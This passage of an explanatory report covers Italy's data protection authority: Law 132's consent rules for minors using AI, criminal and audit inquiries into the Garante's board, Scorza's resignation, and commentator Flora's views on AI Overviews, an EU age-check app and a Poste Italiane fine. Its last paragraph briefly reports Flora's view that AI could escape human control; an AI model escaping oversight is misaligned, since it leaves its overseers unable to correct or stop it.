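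The law also requires a parent's consent before children under 14 can use AI systems or have their data processed in connection with that use. Those aged 14 to 17 can consent to the processing themselves, provided that the information they get is easy to find and understand. Italian children could already consent to online services from the age of 14.

Law 132 is more permissive than what the Garante asked of OpenAI in April 2023. The Garante's eighth condition would have shut out everyone under 13 and required a parent's agreement up to 18. Law 132 lets a 15-year-old decide alone and a 10-year-old use AI with a parent's consent. It does not prescribe a method for checking age, so companies and regulators still have to solve the weakness of the 2023 age gate.

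### The inquiries into the Garante

The Garante is now weaker for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. In autumn 2025 *Report*, an investigative programme on the public channel Rai 3, accused board members of political ties and conflicts of interest. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor, secretary general resigns*, the programme first targeted Agostino Ghiglia over his relations with the governing party Fratelli d'Italia. *Report* had an interest in the dispute, since the Garante had fined it for broadcasting a conversation between a former minister and his wife. But the Garante's staff also called on the board to resign, and the secretary general left only weeks after his appointment.

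On 15 January 2026 the finance police inspected the Garante's offices. Prosecutors in Rome are investigating all four people then on the board for embezzlement and corruption. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor* reports that the investigation covers the board's spending and a suspicion that personal relationships with companies led to lighter penalties, in cases involving Meta and ITA Airways. These are only suspicions, and the reported cases do not include OpenAI's.

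Scorza resigned two days after the inspection, according to AcademicJobs (2026). In his statement, he denied any responsibility for what the prosecutors allege. He wrote that he was stepping back only because the authority needed to be credible in the public's eyes as well as in fact. He also objected that even legitimate inquiries should not be able to damage an independent authority so badly before anyone has established who is responsible.

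The Garante kept working, and its resolution of 26 March 2026, *Modifiche al regolamento n. 1/2019, concernente le procedure interne aventi rilevanza esterna*, lists three board members at the meeting, but not Scorza. The Court of Cassation has meanwhile confirmed that the Garante can still impose a fine after missing the one-year limit for handling a complaint, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy, il termine annuale sul reclamo non fa decadere il potere sanzionatorio*. This helps the Garante because its big cases take a long time.

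In June 2026 the Court of Auditors, which reviews public spending, was also investigating the board's expenses. La Repubblica's *Garante privacy, la Corte dei conti contesta "spese pazze"* put the contested sum at 11,000 euros for 2021 alone, and Ottopagine's *Garante privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026) mentions untraceable taxi rides. These amounts are small for a body that fines companies millions. The suspicion about lighter penalties is much more serious, because it gives any company the Garante fines a reason to ask whether a competitor received a lighter penalty. The board's term runs until July 2027.

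### Flora's later statements

Flora is not known to have commented publicly on the 2024 fine or the Rome judgment. His view of the 2023 order is also undocumented, so it is unclear whether his later statements agree with it. Those statements do give his views on several of the same issues, but most come from the episode notes to "Ciao, Internet!" on Audible, which his team may have helped to write.

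On 13 April 2026 he discussed the accuracy of AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google shows above its search results. The notes describe Google as a curator turned publisher and give an error rate of 9%, with tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or some 570 million an hour, so a 9% error rate would give about 51 million wrong answers an hour if every search produced an AI answer. Many do not, so the real figure must be lower. He evidently thinks that even a small error rate can do harm when so many people receive the answers, and calling Google a publisher suggests that he holds the company responsible for them.

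Four days later he turned to the European Commission's app for checking people's ages online. In the notes, the app is a "teatrino della sicurezza", or security theatre. Researchers had shown that users could get around the check and that the app did not protect biometric data properly. Flora also warned that the system could become a basis for universal surveillance. Better engineering could fix the security holes, but a secure app that everyone has to use would make the worry about surveillance more pressing.

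Flora agreed most clearly with the Garante on 14 May 2026, in an episode about a fine of 12.5 million euros on Poste Italiane, the postal and banking group, and its payments company PostePay. The companies' banking apps required customers to let an anti-fraud system see which other apps were installed and running on their phones. Poste said that European payment rules required this for security, but the Garante answered that a legitimate aim does not justify every means.

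The notes support the Garante's decision. They warn of "function creep", in which an anti-fraud system gradually becomes permanent monitoring, and predict that other banks will have to redesign similar checks if the decision survives the appeals. The Garante had used much the same reasoning in 2023, when it refused to let OpenAI cite its contract with users as a reason to train on their conversations. In both cases a company stretched a valid legal basis to cover more data than it needed. Scorza, with whom Flora had shared a programme, had left the board three months before the Poste decision, so Flora was no longer judging the work of a sitting board member.

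In Leggo's *L'IA non ci sterminerà, ma ci renderà inutili un contratto alla volta* (14 September 2026), Flora called for stricter control of AI. His concern, summed up in the headline, is that AI will not exterminate people but will make them useless one contract at a time. He thought petrol was a better historical comparison for AI than the atomic bomb. He also thought AI could escape human control, though not the way it does in films.
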